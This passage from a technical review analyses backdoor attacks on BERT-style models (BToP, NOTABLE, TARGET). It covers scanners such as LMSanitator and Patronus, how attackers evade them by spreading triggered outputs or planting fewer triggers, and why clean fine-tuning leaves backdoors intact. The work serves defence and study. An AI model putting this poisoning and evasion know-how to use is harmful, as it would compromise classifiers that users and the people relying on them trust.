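The middle row is the most direct test of carry-over, because the common words were not among the anchors. Training the model to predict words like "applause" and "clarinet" was enough to control nearly every SST-2 sentence and tweet, but only about two thirds of the IMDB reviews, so carry-over is not dependable.

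The Twitter result in the top row is harder to explain. "Harmless" and "hate" are natural label words for toxic tweets and were in the common set, yet the attack succeeded only 70.1 per cent of the time. Mei and colleagues suspect that tweets contain too many nonsense words and too few fluent sentences for the common anchors to work well, but they didn't test this. A larger and more varied set of anchors made the attack reliable on all three tasks, with little extra effort for the attacker.

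### Embedding layers or the encoder?

Mei and colleagues also argue that NOTABLE is new because earlier attacks put backdoors into a model's "embedding layers", while NOTABLE puts them into the encoder, the stack of layers that turns the tokens' starting vectors into output vectors. To support this, they froze one part of BERT at a time during poisoning.

| Frozen during poisoning | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
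|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Embeddings | 100 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Encoder | 35.0 | 13.7 | 14.6 |

With the encoder frozen, the backdoor barely worked. Its success rate was below the 18.5 per cent for an unpoisoned BERT on IMDB, and only about 5 points above the unpoisoned level on Twitter.

The attack worked even though the embeddings were frozen. BERT uses one table of embeddings for both input and output, which is standard practice, as Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) note in *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*. Freezing the table therefore fixes both the starting vector for "cf" and the output vectors for "good" and "bad", so the attack must act by changing the mask vector. This also means an attacker can publish a backdoored model with the original's exact embedding table, and comparing the two tables would not reveal the backdoor.

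Mei and colleagues froze layers only while planting NOTABLE, so the experiment does not show that earlier attacks worked differently. Their description of BToP seems to mix up two meanings of "embedding". Xu and colleagues use the word for the mask vector that the encoder outputs, and their method does not confine the changes to the embedding table. NeuBA and POR also fix output vectors. Some attacks do change only the trigger word's embedding, such as EP, which Du and colleagues name, but BToP is not one of them.

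BToP's backdoor loss reaches zero only when the mask vector equals the target vector, while NOTABLE's is low for the many mask vectors that make the anchors much more likely than other words. With NOTABLE, the rest of a triggered text can therefore still affect the mask vector, as long as the anchors remain the most likely words. Triggered texts may then produce a looser cluster of mask vectors for a defender to find than they do with BToP, though Mei and colleagues did not measure this.

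### When the template is the trigger

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TARGET*, used the wording of the template as the trigger instead of a rare token. A template with an emphatic tone, such as "It was unequivocally [MASK].", activates the backdoor, while a milder one, such as "It seemed rather [MASK].", does not. Zhao and colleagues had already used a prompt as a trigger, but they planted the backdoor through the user's training data, whereas Tan and colleagues planted it in the weights before the user downloaded them.

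Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write templates in both tones and used six emphatic and 40 normal ones for poisoning. The training has the same form as for an ordinary backdoor on a known task. The model learns to give the correct label with a normal template and the attacker's label with an emphatic one. The emphatic templates are used only on texts whose true label differs from the attacker's. The researchers made one poisoned model from IMDB reviews for sentiment tasks and another from the Enron emails for spam detection. To simulate users, they then fine-tuned these models on other datasets, with 16 examples per class and normal templates that had not appeared in the poisoning.

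Tan and colleagues then attacked with emphatic templates used in the poisoning and with new ones. The table gives success rates averaged over three sentiment datasets and two spam datasets. ALBERT is a more compact variant of BERT.

| Model | One template from the poisoning | Five templates from the poisoning | One new template | Five new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 99.7 | 99.8 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
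| ALBERT-large | 98.0 | 99.1 | 51.8 | 81.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.0 | 99.2 | 34.1 | 50.2 |

The new templates worked well on BERT but much less well on RoBERTa, where the rate with five templates ranged from 18.3 per cent on Amazon reviews to 96.4 per cent on one of the spam datasets. Tan and colleagues raised the rate by poisoning RoBERTa with groups of templates that used the same emphatic wording. With three templates in each group, it averaged 93.2 per cent on new templates.

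They interpret these results as the transfer of a strong tone, but the model may simply have learned to react to "unequivocally" and a few similar words. They had told GPT-4 to keep the strong words when it wrote the new templates, so "It was unequivocally [MASK]." became "It was unequivocally demonstrated as [MASK]." Emphatic templates without those words would have tested the claim about tone better.

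TARGET also requires an attacker who can change the template. A spammer can put "cf" in an email, but the company's software adds the template, and Tan and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would replace it. The attack makes most sense against a service that lets its customers write the prompt. A spammer could perhaps end an email with an emphatic phrase instead, but the experiments put the trigger words in the template.

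### What the attacker must know about the label words

| Attack | What the poisoning fixes | What the attacker must know about the label words |
|---|---|---|
| BToP | The mask vector | Nothing |
| NOTABLE | A group of words with a shared meaning | Roughly what they will mean |
| TARGET | The label for a known kind of task | What the classes are, and probably the words for them |

BToP requires the least knowledge, but the attacker has to try the triggers on the finished classifier to learn what each one does. With NOTABLE, the attacker can make a reasonable guess, since a trigger tied to positive words will probably make a review look favourable. The guess is less reliable for a spam filter, because "yes" lets a message through if the template's question is whether it is safe, but blocks it if the question is whether it is spam. Mei and colleagues therefore expect the attacker to send a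 few test messages too.

NOTABLE's anchors also suit tasks with two opposed answers better than tasks with many answers. For example, if a classifier sorts news into politics, sports, business and technology, neither "good" nor "bad" corresponds to a topic. Mei and colleagues suggest adding triggers tied to other groups of words, but they focus on two-way classification. None of their six tasks has more classes than CB, which has three.

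Users can make their label words harder to predict by letting software choose them. The method of Gao and colleagues starts from the words to which the downloaded model gives the highest probability for each class's training examples, and an attacker can't list these in advance. This protects only weakly against NOTABLE, because its anchor search also looks for words that the model associates with a class, and the anchors it found also worked for label words that weren't among them. It should not protect against BToP, which doesn't depend on the choice of label words.

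## Checking downloaded weights for a backdoor

Choosing unusual label words gives little protection, so a careful user will want to check the weights before adapting them. Searching for the trigger works poorly on a model that is not yet a classifier. Wei and colleagues' scanner, LMSanitator, instead searches for the abnormal output that a trigger causes. It detects BToP well, but there appears to be no published test of it on NOTABLE.

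### Why searching for the trigger fails

A user could insert each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens into a few sentences and check whether any of them causes strange output. This search could miss triggers longer than one token, such as "cf", which BERT splits into "c" and "##f". Testing every pair would mean trying about 900 million combinations.

A longer search needs guidance, usually from the gradient, which shows what small change to the input would do most to bring about the suspected misbehaviour. This works well for images because a slightly altered pixel is still a valid pixel. But words are discrete, and a vector close to one token's embedding generally isn't the embedding of any other token. PICCOLO, a scanner from 2022, gets round this by treating the trigger as a weighted mixture of words and adjusting those weights, but it can only find words on its list. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which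 compares trigger searches on newer language models, leaves PICCOLO out of its tests on the trigger "mb" because "mb" isn't on that list.

These searches also need a target label. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the usual objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p(y^* \mid x \oplus t)\right]$$

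Here *x* is a clean text that does not belong to class *y\**, and *x ⊕ t* is the same text with a candidate trigger *t* added. The program tries each class as *y\** and looks for a *t* that makes the model assign every text to that class. Even on a finished classifier, it has to ignore words that are legitimate evidence for a class. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which shifts any sound model's output toward the positive class when added to a review.

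Freshly downloaded weights have no classes to test as the backdoor's target. Any word in the vocabulary could be the target *y\**, but Mei and colleagues argue that there are too many to search. Chen and colleagues point out that their own attack, BadPre, has no target, so searching for one can't detect the attack. The user could instead train a temporary classifier on the weights and scan that. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) examines this approach for image models and concludes that the defender would have to know the attacker's target and a task that includes it.

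Wei and colleagues tried the temporary-classifier approach with PICCOLO. They poisoned 12 models with POR, planting six triggers in each, and trained a news-topic classifier on every model. They ran PICCOLO 20 times per model, five times for each of the four topics. Only eight of the 240 runs converged on an answer, and none of the answers was a planted trigger. This was not an entirely fair test of PICCOLO, because they removed its final step, which assumes that the backdoor is in the classifier head. POR also fixes the vector at [CLS], so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors at [MASK].

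T-Miner trains a second model to make small changes to texts that alter the suspect classifier's answer, in the hope that the changes will reveal the trigger. *T-Miner* (2021) reports an accuracy of 98.75 per cent on 1,100 text classifiers. When Mei and colleagues tried it on nine clean models and nine poisoned with NOTABLE, it detected only one of the poisoned models and classed the other 17 as clean. T-Miner had already scored below 60 per cent on other backdoors in large models of the same general type, so this result doesn't show that NOTABLE is unusually well hidden.

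### Searching for the abnormal output

LMSanitator relies on two effects of a backdoor that fixes an output vector. Adding the trigger moves the output far from its original position, and different sentences with the same trigger produce almost the same output. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

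| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Poisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Different sentences, both with the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different sentences, neither with the trigger | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Neither effect depends on a label, so a program can look for them before the user has chosen a task. LMSanitator does so in five steps:

1. It loads two copies of the suspect model, freezes both, and gives them the same ordinary sentences. Wei and colleagues used 2,000 from Wikipedia.
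2. In one copy, it inserts seven adjustable vectors at a random place among the token embeddings. Seven is enough to imitate a trigger of up to about three words.
3. It compares the two copies' outputs at a chosen token, which for prompt-based classifiers should be [MASK], and adjusts the seven vectors to reduce a loss.
4. It records the output if the loss falls far enough, then starts again from a different point.
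5. It discards false finds.

The inserted vectors don't have to match any real words, so the search can use gradients. The drawback is that a successful scan finds the target vector but not the trigger.

With the default weights, the loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_p(x), h(x)\big) \;-\; H \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_i \mathrm{MSE}\big(h_p(x), c_i\big)$$

where *h*(*x*) is the ordinary mask vector for sentence *x*, *h_p*(*x*) is the mask vector after the program has inserted its seven vectors *p*, and MSE is the mean squared difference.

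The first term is the distance loss, which falls as the inserted vectors move the output further from normal. Suppose mask vectors contained just two numbers, and two sentences normally gave (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.2). If the inserted vectors turn both outputs into (1, −1), the mean squared differences are 1.8 and 2.0, so the distance loss is −1.9. An odd but harmless phrase might give (0.6, 0.7) and (−0.5, 0.1), which makes the distance loss about −0.02.

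The second term, the diversity loss, falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike. For each number in the mask vector, the program computes the Shannon entropy, *H*, of its values across a batch of 32 sentences. Entropy measures how evenly a total is shared out, and it reaches its maximum, ln 32 (about 3.466), when all 32 values are equal.

The third term is the path loss, which steers the search away from the vectors it has already found, *c_i*. As published, the formula uses the distance to the farthest of these. The nearest would be a more natural choice, since moving away from the farthest could bring the search closer to another. The term still helped in one poisoned BERT, where the search found three distinct target vectors in 53 attempts with it and two in 1,000 attempts without it.

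The program has to restart the search many times because the loss is nearly flat around most starting points, where the gradient is of little use. With a single target vector planted in RoBERTa-large, only about one attempt in 20 succeeded. Each restart begins from the embeddings of different words. The program takes large steps until it reaches a steep slope, then takes steps 100 times smaller to avoid overshooting.

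Some finds are false positives. The inserted vectors may contain numbers larger or smaller than any in the model's real embeddings, so no text could produce them. Or the vectors may change the output a lot but still give different outputs for different sentences, which also happens in clean models. The program removes this second kind by requiring an entropy of at least about 3.446, very close to the maximum. If any find remains after 30 attempts, the program reports a backdoor.

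A scan of this length took 6 to 44 minutes on an RTX 3090, depending on the model, so anyone with a good consumer graphics card could run it.

### How often the scan is right

Wei and colleagues tested the scanner on 960 models, half clean and half poisoned. Each poisoned model had six triggers chosen at random from a list of 200 words and two-word phrases. The clean models were the original public models after ordinary fine-tuning. For the [MASK] tests, they poisoned 30 models of each type with BToP.

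| Model | Clean models flagged at [MASK] | Poisoned models missed at [MASK] | Accuracy at [MASK] | Accuracy in all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 96.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100% | 93.3% |
| BERT-base | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 100% | 98.0% |

The last column includes backdoors that fix the output at [CLS] or at ordinary tokens. Over all 960 models, accuracy was 92.8 per cent.

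The [MASK] results are probably close to a best case. The scanner needs different thresholds and step sizes for different models, and Wei's team chose them using five extra models of each type, all poisoned with BToP, the same attack they used in the [MASK] test. Their counts give an overall accuracy of 97.9 per cent at [MASK], but 91.1 per cent on the other attacks with the same settings. On RoBERTa-large, the scan missed 11 of the 30 models poisoned with NeuBA. The attacks themselves or the different output tokens may explain some of the gap in accuracy. The lower figure may be the better guide for users, since they don't know which attack to expect.

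A positive result isn't proof of a backdoor either. At [MASK], the scan flagged 4 of 120 clean models and caught 119 of 120 poisoned ones. Suppose one in 100 models on a public site had such a backdoor. Among 10,000 models, the scan would flag about 99 of the 100 poisoned ones and 330 of the 9,900 clean ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. A warning may be reason enough for a user to download a different model, but not to accuse the person who uploaded the flagged one.

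A user who wants to keep a flagged model and block triggered inputs while it runs has to find as many of the target vectors as possible. Wei and colleagues ran a longer search for them, with up to 1,000 restarts. In 42 poisoned models of 12 types, it found 239 of the 252 planted vectors, or 94.8 per cent. It would still have found 228 if it had stopped once 200 restarts in a row had found nothing new. The search also found vectors that nobody had planted, which were blends of planted ones, such as the output when both "qt" and "pt" appear in a text. The search took between about three and a half hours and a day per model.

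The longer search also worked on the two NeuBA models from Hugging Face, finding all six target vectors in the RoBERTa model and five of the six in the BERT model. Wei's team had not poisoned these published files themselves, so they were a more realistic test than most. But the team knew in advance that the files contained backdoors, and NeuBA fixes the output at [CLS], so the result is weak evidence that the search would find an unknown backdoor at [MASK].

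### What it costs an attacker to evade the scan

An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can plant fewer triggers, which leaves fewer target vectors to find. With one trigger instead of six, the scan detected 77 to 80 per cent of poisoned RoBERTa-large models and at least 97 per cent of the other three types. The RoBERTa-large figure is roughly consistent with the success rate of one attempt in 20. If the attempts were independent, 30 would find the vector with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent, and 60 would raise this to 95 per cent. A user can therefore counter this tactic by scanning for longer. With only one target vector, the attacker also may not get the label they want.

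Spreading out the triggered outputs so they no longer cluster is more effective against the scan but also weakens the attack. Wei and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base poisoned with BToP, using 30 models at each of five levels of spreading. They measured the attack on news-topic classifiers they built from these models with soft prompts.

| Spreading | Clean accuracy | Trigger causes any wrong answer | Trigger causes the intended answer | Poisoned models detected |
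|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second level | 87 | 99 | 91 | 93 |
| Third level | 87 | 86 | 52 | 63 |
| Fourth level | 85 | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| Most | 82 | 17 | 9 | 0 |

The attacker can escape detection completely only by giving up most of the attack's power. But the third row should worry users more than the last two, because more than a third of the poisoned models at that level passed the scan, while the triggers still caused errors in 86 per cent of texts. Someone who only wants a filter to make mistakes, or who can upload several models, might accept that risk of detection.

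In another test, the attacker kept the triggered outputs closer to ordinary ones. Even at the strongest setting, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.6 per cent. At that setting, the attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time, and the scan caught 77 per cent of the models. Using common words as triggers didn't help the attacker, which is consistent with the scan not searching for particular words.

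Detection may also depend on how intensively the attacker trains the backdoor. Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO and two other detectors on finished classifiers, and found that training the backdoor either more or less intensively than usual made it harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. One detector's accuracy on hate-speech classifiers fell from 100 per cent to zero. They did not test LMSanitator, which works differently. The 960-model test of LMSanitator left out poisoned models whose training had not fully converged, so the results don't show how well it finds lightly trained backdoors.

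### Newer scanners

Patronus, a 2025 scanner from Zhao and colleagues, also searches for trigger words, but it measures their effect on the model's output vector instead of on a label. It starts with several random words and uses the gradient to estimate how replacing them with each word in the vocabulary would change the loss. It then swaps in the most promising replacements and repeats. The loss has the same contrastive form as UOR's, but Patronus keeps the weights fixed and looks for words that already produce tight, separate clusters of outputs.

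A candidate counts as a trigger if the outputs for a sentence with and without it have a cosine similarity below 0.4, and the outputs for different sentences that contain it have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Patronus detected 435 of 436 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 15 clean ones. However, a scanner that wrongly flagged 18 per cent of clean models would still raise no false alarm on 15 of them about one time in 20. Patronus usefully gives the user actual words to test, but only 41 per cent of the single-token triggers it reported were ones that the researchers had planted. The rest seem to be side effects of planting several triggers at once. Patronus also missed more of the trigger words that the model splits into several tokens, finding between 77 and 86 per cent of them in its most thorough search.

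Zhao's team also reports that Patronus beats LMSanitator, but they tested a version of LMSanitator that they had rebuilt to search for words, not the original. They object to searching outputs mainly because fine-tuning moves the target vectors. That matters for monitoring the finished classifier, but not for scanning the weights before anyone adapts them. They tested Patronus on NeuBA and POR, but not on BToP. Its checks could also be applied to the mask vector, but their accuracy there is unknown.

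Other recent scanners address different kinds of model. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) covers the text encoders of models that handle both images and text. Its scanner achieved an F1 score of 89.9 per cent on 3,600 models, a measure that accounts for both missed backdoors and false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, which checks chatbots by reconstructing the response that the attacker wants, an idea similar to LMSanitator's. TABDet, in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), is "task-agnostic" in the sense that one detector can check models built for different tasks, not that it is designed for weights without a task.

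### The gap for backdoors that fix a word

Nobody appears to have published a test of an output-based scan on NOTABLE or TARGET. T-Miner is the only model scan that Mei and colleagues report testing on NOTABLE, and its results can't be used to predict how well LMSanitator would work.

LMSanitator may be less effective against NOTABLE than against BToP, because NOTABLE's triggered texts may form a looser cluster. The distance loss would probably still respond to the trigger, but if the outputs differ too much between sentences, the filter may discard the backdoor as a false find even after the search converges on it. Loosening the filter might help, at the risk of more false alarms.

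A scanner might do better by comparing the words the model predicts at [MASK] instead of the vectors, but this idea is untested. If one inserted phrase makes the model predict "good" and "yes" in thousands of unrelated sentences, that is suspicious even if the mask vectors differ. For now, a clean result from LMSanitator is good evidence against a BToP backdoor but weak evidence against a NOTABLE one.

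### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

Attackers usually start from a well-known public model, so the user can often obtain the original. If the uploader claims that a model is an exact copy of RoBERTa, its weights should match the official ones, and any difference shows that someone has changed them. Comparing the weights would expose both BToP and NOTABLE. It doesn't help when the uploader claims to have improved the model, because then the weights should differ.

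*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that searches such differences for the trigger without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token, and compares this with the changes in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same original. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small generative models, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. The method worked even though the embeddings had not changed, and it doesn't require the trigger to produce a fixed vector. Both properties would be useful against NOTABLE, but Khilar did not test masked language models.

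This method is also easier to evade than LMSanitator. When an attacker trained the model to evade it, the method found no trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. Khilar also summarises proofs that, in some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection of the weights would reveal. The proofs don't cover backdoors planted by ordinary training, as in BToP and NOTABLE, and some theoretical work suggests that inspection can recover those.

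## Why training on clean examples leaves the backdoor in place

Because a scan can miss a backdoor, a user might hope that their own training will remove it. Both head fine-tuning and prompt-based fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and the user's examples are clean. Yet BToP and NOTABLE kept almost all their power after such training. There are three plausible explanations:

- Prompting keeps the pretrained word-prediction layer, so the classifier still turns the mask vector into words much as it did when the attacker planted the backdoor.
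- Training on a few examples changes the weights only slightly.
- Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so wrong answers on triggered texts never add to the loss, and training doesn't correct them.

A backdoor can survive without the word-prediction layer. Head fine-tuning discards that layer, yet NeuBA's best triggers still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

Xu and colleagues designed BToP on the assumption that prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model little. But a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the answers. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-base with a prompt on 16 examples per class of SST-2. This raised accuracy from 79.0 to 88.3 per cent, removing nearly half of the errors. A good explanation has to account for why such training corrects so many ordinary errors but has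 so little effect on triggered texts.

### How training on one text affects another

Malladi and colleagues study fine-tuning with a first-order approximation, which treats the model's output as a straight-line function of its weights. Let *f*(*x*; *θ*) be the output for text *x* when the weights are *θ*. In a two-class task, this could be the score of "good" minus the score of "bad". Then

$$f(x;\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx f(x;\theta_{\text{old}}) + \nabla f(x;\theta_{\text{old}})\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}})$$

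The gradient ∇*f* lists how fast the output changes as each weight increases. Suppose a model has a single weight *θ* and its output is *θ*². At *θ* = 3, the gradient is 6. If *θ* rises to 3.1, the linear approximation gives 9.6, and the true output is 9.61. If *θ* rises to 5, it gives 21, but the true output is 25. The approximation is accurate only when the weights change little.

Now suppose the user trains on one clean example, *x_t*. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by −*η χ_t* ∇*f*(*x_t*). Here *η* is the learning rate, and *χ_t* is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which shows how wrong the classifier is. If the classifier gives a positive review a probability of 0.6 of being positive, *χ_t* is −0.4. At a probability of 0.95, it is only −0.05. Negative reviews have the opposite sign. Putting this change into the approximation gives the effect on any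 other text *x*:

$$f(x;\theta_t) - f(x;\theta_{t-1}) \approx -\eta\,\chi_t\,K(x,x_t), \qquad K(x,x_t) = \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x_t)$$

The neural tangent kernel, *K*, measures how much the gradients of the model's outputs on two texts overlap. Training on one text greatly changes the output on another only if both outputs depend on the same weights in a similar way.

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the model has only two weights, and the positive review with *χ_t* = −0.4 has gradient (2, 0). A second review with gradient (1.5, 0.5) has an overlap of 3 with the first, so its output rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.12. A text with gradient (0.1, 3) has an overlap of only 0.2, so its output rises by 0.008.

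If the gradients also stay roughly the same throughout training, the starting weights are enough to calculate all the overlaps. Malladi and colleagues use the term "kernel behaviour" for training in which the gradients stay roughly the same and the first-order approximation holds.

They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning can behave like this, assuming that pretrained models get better at the prompted task as they get wider, and that an infinitely wide one would solve it without any training. The errors *χ* then shrink towards zero, so the model needs only a mild adjustment. A new classifier with random weights makes large errors at first, however good the pretrained model is. Keeping the word-prediction layer may therefore indirectly help a backdoor, because training has less to correct.

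### Where the approximation held and where it failed

To test this, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with prompts on 14 tasks, using five random training sets for each task and either 16 or 64 examples per class. They checked three things:

1. Could a classifier built from the starting gradients alone reach at least 90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance?
2. Did the first-order approximation account for at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning?
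3. Did the kernel stay roughly the same during training?

The starting gradients were consistently good enough for 12 of the 14 tasks, and training showed kernel behaviour on eight of those. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the first-order approximation reached 87.5 per cent accuracy, close to the 88.3 per cent that real training reached.

Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. TREC sorts questions by type, MPQA sorts short phrases by opinion, and MNLI, SNLI and QNLI concern how two texts relate to each other. With 16 examples per class of MNLI, the kernel approximation reached 43.6 per cent accuracy, lower than the untrained model's 48.1 per cent, while real training reached 56.8 per cent.

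Malladi and colleagues attribute these failures to prompts that don't resemble the model's pretraining. For example, the TREC template adds only a [MASK] token and a colon before the question, and "It was [MASK]." reads oddly after an MPQA phrase of one or two words. The learning rate can also matter. On AG News, the gradients at the start of training were enough to solve the task, but training with Adam, the usual optimiser, did not show kernel behaviour at the learning rates that gave the best accuracy.

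The researchers chose the cut-offs for these checks by hand, so the count of eight tasks is only a rough guide. They tested only one model. Their theory covers only the early part of training with Adam, so it may not describe the much longer training that NOTABLE survived, on thousands of examples.

### What this implies for a triggered text

Malladi and colleagues studied only clean models, but their formula suggests why a backdoor might survive. The argument that follows is an inference from it. Let *x̃* be a text with a trigger, and let *x*₁ to *x_T* be the clean examples in *T* training steps. Adding up the effects of all the steps gives

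$$f(\tilde x;\theta_T) - f(\tilde x;\theta_0) \approx -\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\chi_t\,K(\tilde x,x_t)$$

The output for the triggered text therefore changes only to the extent that its gradient overlaps with those of the clean examples. Suppose the text with gradient (0.1, 3) in the earlier example is triggered. If its output started at −4, firmly "bad", reaching zero would take 500 steps of 0.008. The outputs for the clean reviews would change 15 times as fast. As the classifier learned these reviews, *χ* would shrink, and so would the effect on the triggered text.

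The formula combines two of the explanations. Small weight changes make the approximation accurate, and the lack of triggers in the training data could keep the overlaps small. If the training data did include triggered texts with correct answers, their gradients would probably overlap strongly with those of other triggered texts. Consistent with this, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that training on 512 clean prompts with the known trigger added cut average attack success from 95 to 1 per cent.

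How small the overlap is depends on which weights the two outputs share. Three groups of weights matter:

- **The trigger's input embedding.** The embedding of "cf" has no effect on texts without "cf". If the classifier compares only the label words, clean training leaves this embedding alone, apart from a slight shrinking that some optimisers apply to all weights.
- **The output embeddings of the label words.** The gradient of the score *E_w · h* with respect to *E_w* is just *h*. If *f* is the difference between two such scores, these embeddings add 2*h*(*x̃*) · *h*(*x_t*) to the overlap. This is small when the triggered and clean mask vectors are nearly at right angles. In the poisoned BERT that the Patronus team measured, output vectors for the same sentence with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of only 0.08.
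- **The encoder.** Every text passes through these weights, so a triggered text could still overlap with clean ones here. Malladi and colleagues measured overlaps only between ordinary texts, so their results don't show how large this part is in a poisoned model.

Even a large overlap could strengthen the backdoor or leave it unchanged. Suppose a trigger produces "good" and the triggered text's gradient overlaps with those of positive reviews. Training on those reviews then pushes the triggered output further towards "good". This could happen with NOTABLE, whose triggered mask vectors are meant to resemble those of positive texts. Only overlap with negative reviews would push the output away from "good". If a triggered text overlaps equally with both classes, and the classifier is equally wrong about both, the two effects cancel out.

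Malladi and colleagues show that, early in training, Adam can be treated as changing every weight by the same amount, with the gradient determining only the direction. The change in the triggered output then depends on the overlap between the triggered text's gradient and the signs of the clean examples' gradients. Adam's steps also don't shrink automatically as *χ* gets smaller, so the triggered output may keep changing for longer.

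A backdoor doesn't seem to need kernel behaviour to survive. Malladi and colleagues found that a kernel built from the starting gradients performed poorly on sentiment tasks when the template was just a [MASK] token after the text. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of template as one of their four for SST, and BToP's attack success rate averaged 99.9 per cent across the four. The rate with this template must therefore have been over 99 per cent.

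The formula still describes each small training step in such cases if it uses the current gradients instead of the starting ones. But a user can no longer use it to predict from the downloaded weights how the overlaps will develop, and so can't calculate in advance how much clean training would remove a backdoor.

### Mask vectors after training

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' plots, which show a gap between triggered and clean mask vectors. We would expect this gap if clean training had little effect on the triggered output.

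The plots don't show how far the triggered vectors moved, because they include only vectors from after the training. The triggered vectors could have moved far from the target vector and still be separate from those of the clean texts. Two dimensions also capture only part of the variation in vectors of 1,024 numbers. Measuring the distance to the target vector before and after training would be more informative. The plots also don't help distinguish between the three explanations, since all three predict that the groups stay apart.

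### Accidental triggers in clean models

Xu and colleagues' experiments with accidental triggers offer more indirect evidence. To find these triggers, they hid one word in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and searched for phrases that, when inserted near the gap, made RoBERTa-large least likely to predict the hidden word. The search started with random words and used gradients to choose replacements. If such a phrase also misleads classifiers that other people build from the model, a weakness in the pretrained model has survived the classifiers' training.

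For comparison, the researchers searched for phrases that changed the [CLS] vector the most and tested them on classifiers built by head fine-tuning. The table shows how often five-token phrases changed a correct answer. Random phrases are the baseline, because any odd string of words can cause some errors.

| Task | Prompts, random phrases | Prompts, searched phrases | Head fine-tuning, random phrases | Head fine-tuning, searched phrases |
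|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7 | 36.0 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| Fake news | 12.8 | 61.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Hate speech | 29.2 | 51.1 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| IMDB | 8.1 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| SST | 33.0 | 62.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| AG News | 5.6 | 43.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 17.7 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

Searching for a phrase raised the success rate by about 32 points in models adapted with prompts, but by only about 2 points under head fine-tuning. With prompts, the results varied widely between templates, especially on AG News, and the phrases succeeded less often with plain-language templates than with a bare [MASK] token.

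Xu and colleagues argue that head fine-tuning makes the phrases less effective because it changes the [CLS] vector drastically. Their plots do show a large change, but they also show that the phrases hardly moved the [CLS] vector before fine-tuning, so there may have been little for the training to undo. The low success rates could mean that the search failed, in which case they are weak evidence of how well head fine-tuning removes a real weakness.

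The success under prompts is also only weak evidence that fine-tuning leaves the weights nearly unchanged. The same phrases, found on RoBERTa-large, succeeded about 41 per cent of the time on classifiers built from BERT-large, whose weights were trained separately. The phrases may therefore exploit something that both models learned from similar text, and may not depend on the exact weights.

Above all, nobody had planted a backdoor in these models. Accidental triggers became weaker as the number of clean examples grew, while BToP's success barely changed with up to 128 examples per class.

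The overlap argument suggests a possible reason. Accidental triggers moved the mask vector less than planted ones did, so texts with accidental triggers probably remained more like clean texts, and training on clean texts would affect them more. Xu and colleagues did not measure the overlaps, so this is only a guess.

### The prompt or the shortage of data?

Most of the BToP experiments combined a prompt with very few training examples, so the backdoor might survive mainly because data is scarce, and the prompt might have little effect. If so, a user with a large training set would be much safer, even with a prompt.

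Results from other attacks suggest that a backdoor needs neither a small training set nor a prompt to survive fine-tuning. NOTABLE survived prompt-based fine-tuning on thousands of examples, and NeuBA survived fine-tuning without a prompt. But these attacks differ in their triggers, models and targets, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. A proper test would fine-tune the same poisoned weights with and without a prompt, using several amounts of data for each.

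Malladi and colleagues varied these two factors separately, but in clean models. Each cell below gives the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the accuracy of a classifier built from the starting gradients alone.

| Task and method | 16 examples per class | 64 examples per class | 512 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, with a prompt | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
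| SST-2, without a prompt | 79.7 / 62.3 | 85.6 / 77.7 | 91.4 / 85.9 |
| TREC, with a prompt | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |
| TREC, without a prompt | 62.7 / 58.7 | 86.8 / 81.9 | 97.2 / 93.3 |

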